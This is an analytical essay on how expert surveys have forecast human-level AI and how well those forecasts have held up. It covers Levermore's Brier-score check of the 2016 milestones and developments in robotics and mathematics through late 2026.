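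Two-thirds of researchers saw progress speeding up, yet the predicted dates for human-level AI stayed the same or moved later. Some researchers may have already expected the acceleration, as Selman's and Russell's comments suggest. Others may have thought that labelling photographs and winning at Go had little to do with the remaining problems. In 2017, Walsh still counted handling objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language among the fundamental difficulties. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking researchers what they thought deep learning could eventually do.

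### When researchers were asked directly

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each about the limits of deep learning as a route to HLMI. HLMI here means algorithms that together match average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were mostly philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. The interviewees named 40 limitations.

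The researchers all considered deep learning useful, but they disagreed about whether more data and computing power would overcome its limits. The optimists were impressed that trained networks handled new examples so well, and thought that reasoning and planning might emerge as networks grew. Some found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. One said existing techniques would certainly work "given evolutionary amounts of compute", meaning computation on the scale of evolution.

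The pessimists, who often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence, thought essential insights were missing. One said, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere." They believed that deep learning needed disproportionately more data for each new ability, which would make scaling it up infeasible or wasteful, and that its successes so far might have been only on the easy problems.

Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions: whether networks form abstract concepts, whether their ability to generalize justifies optimism, whether they can build causal models of the world, whether they will learn to plan if their environment is complex enough, and whether learning requires intervening in a real environment. Optimists and pessimists often cited the same issue to support opposite conclusions. Cremer chose the interviewees for variety, so the interviews cannot show how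 common each view was. Some of the 40 limitations were soon outdated. For example, networks' difficulty with building and analysing grammatical sentences was no longer a serious obstacle by 2023.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers who work on language and found that 57% agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to artificial general intelligence. A large minority did not agree, several years after deep learning had taken over their field.

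For its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% answered questions on reasoning and 31% on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. The question was also narrower than whether deep learning would lead to general AI, since a researcher who expected neural networks to produce it with one more good idea could have answered "very unlikely".

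Many respondents thought more than one extra idea would be needed. AAAI reports that 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The other 38% put the share at a quarter or less.

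## How do the forecasts look in December 2026?

### What can be checked so far

Most of the dates for HLMI are still in the future, but two of the 10% dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI, under the older definition, by 2022. In the 2016 aggregate forecast, the chance of the stricter version by 2025 was also 10%. Neither arrived in time, but that hardly counts against the forecasters, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

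The 32 milestones are a better test. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each would become feasible, and the aggregate forecast gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. If the forecasts were well calibrated, at least about ten of the 20 should have become feasible by then, along with a few of the other 12.

A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This makes the forecasts harder to check, because a task may be feasible even if no one has publicly demonstrated it. Respondents expected programs to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds within three years, the shortest wait on the list. More than six years later, no program had publicly done so. The game may have been harder than it looked,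 or perhaps no leading lab wanted to spend a year on it.

### The score in February 2023

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 milestones about six and a half years after the survey. A lab may need up to a year to complete a task that is already feasible, so Levermore (2023) compared what labs had publicly shown by February 2023 with what respondents had expected after 5.5 years. Respondents had expected about nine milestones to be met, and Levermore judged that labs had met 10, with 90% confidence that the true number was between 7 and 15.

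A forecaster can predict the right total but be wrong about which milestones are reached, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

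The respondents scored 0.21. Levermore then rescored their forecasts with all the dates moved. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and making every wait 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, also worsened the score. Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

That is a little generous. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met and gave each a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Respondents therefore scored well almost entirely because they got the total about right, and they showed little skill at picking which tasks would come first. Levermore found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a much worse score, 0.31, but that was a single random shuffle, and a confident forecast assigned to the wrong task worsens the score more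 than a cautious one does.

The method was also rough, as Levermore says. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% at 5.5 years. Six of the ten successes were rounded to 10%, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. A finer method would probably have improved the score slightly. Levermore also used only the fixed-probability answers, which tended to be more optimistic than the other half, and made some subjective judgments about what counted as success.

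After rounding, eight milestones had a forecast chance of 50% or more, and labs had met four of them. The four they missed were laundry and three games: Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Labs had also met six milestones with a 10% chance, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. In Levermore's summary, AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

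### Eight milestones after ten years

The forecasts below are from Grace and colleagues and combine both types of question, so they differ from the medians Levermore used.

| Milestone | Wait for a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Late: unmet in February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 8 years (2024) | Unmet in February 2023, very probably met since |
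| Write simple Python code | 8.2 years (2024) | Early: met by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 years (2024) | Unmet in February 2023, unclear since |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 years (2026) | Unmet in February 2023, almost certainly met since |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years (2028) | Early: April 2026 |
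| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years (2050) | Early: almost certainly met |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 43.4 years (2059) | Early: met in part, at least |

Levermore's verdicts on essays and translation date from about three months after ChatGPT's release, and language models have improved enormously since then. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The labs behind such models could very likely produce a good school essay about whaling, the survey's example. But the essay also had to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that detects copied text. If the requirement also covers newer tools meant to detect machine writing, it is less clear whether the essay would pass.

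The running milestone came after a year of rapid progress. In April 2026 a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor finished a half-marathon on the roads of Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than anyone has ever run that distance. The previous year's winning robot had needed 2 hours and 40 minutes, so anyone scoring this milestone in 2025 might reasonably have called it far off. Smithsonian magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* recounts that the robot crashed into a barricade and fell near the end, and that people helped it up. That would be a problem in a real race, but the milestone only requires that a lab could do it.

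When another robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds that August, Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reported that roboticists consider sprinting the easy part. Running repeats one motion over a predictable surface, while folding laundry is harder because every crumpled shirt is different. The games in Beijing where the robot ran also included warehouse work and factory-style assembly, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* concludes that they revealed how much work remained before robots could operate reliably in the real world. That is a reason to doubt that laundry and LEGO are solved, though a task can be feasible before robots do it reliably in people's homes.

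Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). This didn't settle the Putnam milestone, because the Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A lab that can produce research of this kind could surely, within a year, build a system that matches the best undergraduates and so meets the Putnam milestone.

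The research milestone is stricter. The system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and it must also come up with the theorems. The 2026 proofs easily meet the standard of a top journal, and there were arguably enough of them to count as "routinely". But people had stated both conjectures long before, so proving them doesn't show that a machine can decide what is worth proving. Stating a new theorem is often easier than settling a famous old one, though choosing a good one takes taste. The famous proofs alone don't show that a leading lab could meet the full wording within a year, but one probably could.

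According to the fixed-probability medians that Levermore lists, respondents gave the research milestone a 10% chance within ten years and the Putnam a 10% chance only after 15. The typical respondent would therefore have considered what happened unlikely but possible. Many also seem to have expected machines to learn to prove theorems almost last, 38 years after learning to fold laundry, but the actual order was closer to the reverse.

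### Later surveys

| Survey | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machines better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2060 |
| 2023 | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2047 |
| 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2019 figure comes from the newly contacted researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The most obvious explanation for the shift is the launch of ChatGPT, which happened between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, compared with 738 from two in 2022, but researchers from the new venues held much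 the same opinions as those from the old ones. The shift was also too large to be explained by chance.

The forecast date for full automation of labor moved even more. It went from the late 2130s in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, then to 2116 a year later. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, so researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about full automation than about the steps towards it.

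Some individual tasks had moved earlier before ChatGPT. By the averaging method in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the date for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 in the 2016 answers to 2034 in the 2019 ones. (Grace and colleagues' own method had put the 2016 date at 2049, so ten of those years depend on the arithmetic.)

Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023. This shift is partly an artefact of the method, so it overstates any growth in pessimism. The 2023 survey kept every task from 2016, including any that machines could already do, and the fitted probability curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so they can only produce future dates. A task that became feasible in 2020, as forecast, would still appear to have slipped by several years.

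The most recent large panel of experts gives a slightly later date than the 2023 survey, but for a different event. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor. This definition is looser than the 2016 one because it leaves out physical work, allows some failures and permits a higher cost. But the date is for when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

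The median date of 2050 also assumes that such agreement happens at all. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of it before 2100. Multiplying that by the even chance of a date by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% some time in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a date of 2047. The experts were also uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 on the same assumption.

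A few specialists expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than the world's best human team and no AI. The median answer to the 2016 fixed-probability question was that AI researchers' jobs would be automated in 50 years, in 2066. The gap of almost 40 years gives some idea of how widely serious opinion now varies, though the update is the work of six people, not a survey, and they wrote it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

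Grace ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts listed the survey's results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since.

### How much trust the dates deserve

Grace and colleagues raised this doubt in their paper on the 2016 survey. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation from past trends, and they grant that AI may be even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. They were still optimistic about forecasting AI, for two reasons. First, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power has been very regular over decades, as have some trends in AI performance, and researchers who know these trends can use them to make forecasts. Second, the average of many people's forecasts is often much better than a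 randomly chosen person's forecast.

Both points are right, but they help less with HLMI than with a narrower question. Extending a trend to a date requires knowing what level on the graph counts as success, and there is no agreed level for "every task". Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that most people share, and most of the 31 people who gave a date for the mathematical research milestone seem to have shared one.

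Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions. They still thought the answers justified research into superintelligence, since experts considered it likely within decades and possibly very bad. That argument holds even if the dates are off by 20 years.

Grace says something similar in the 2025 *FAQ*, calling the forecasts rough estimates and seeing little reason to think them highly reliable. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that decisions about whether to rush or regulate a technology depend on guesses about the future anyway. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. This is a good reason to run the surveys, though it gives little support for planning around 2061 in particular.

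Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration. The 2016 milestones partly meet that need, but Levermore warns that being right about them may not mean being right about human-level AI. One reason is that, under the 2016 definition, HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. Forecasts for mathematics could therefore be 30 years too late without making the HLMI date equally late, but forecasts that were too early for manual tasks, such as handling cloth, could make the HLMI date too early. The older definition requires machines to be capable of only most professions, so a few difficult tasks affect it less.

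Over shorter periods, experts have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while AI company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low. The 2026 panel's forecast fits this pattern. Its median expert expected the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the questions went out on 20 April, but METR's figure for Mythos, published on 8 May, was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

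Sarma and colleagues also describe a 2025 panel that estimated the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in 2026.
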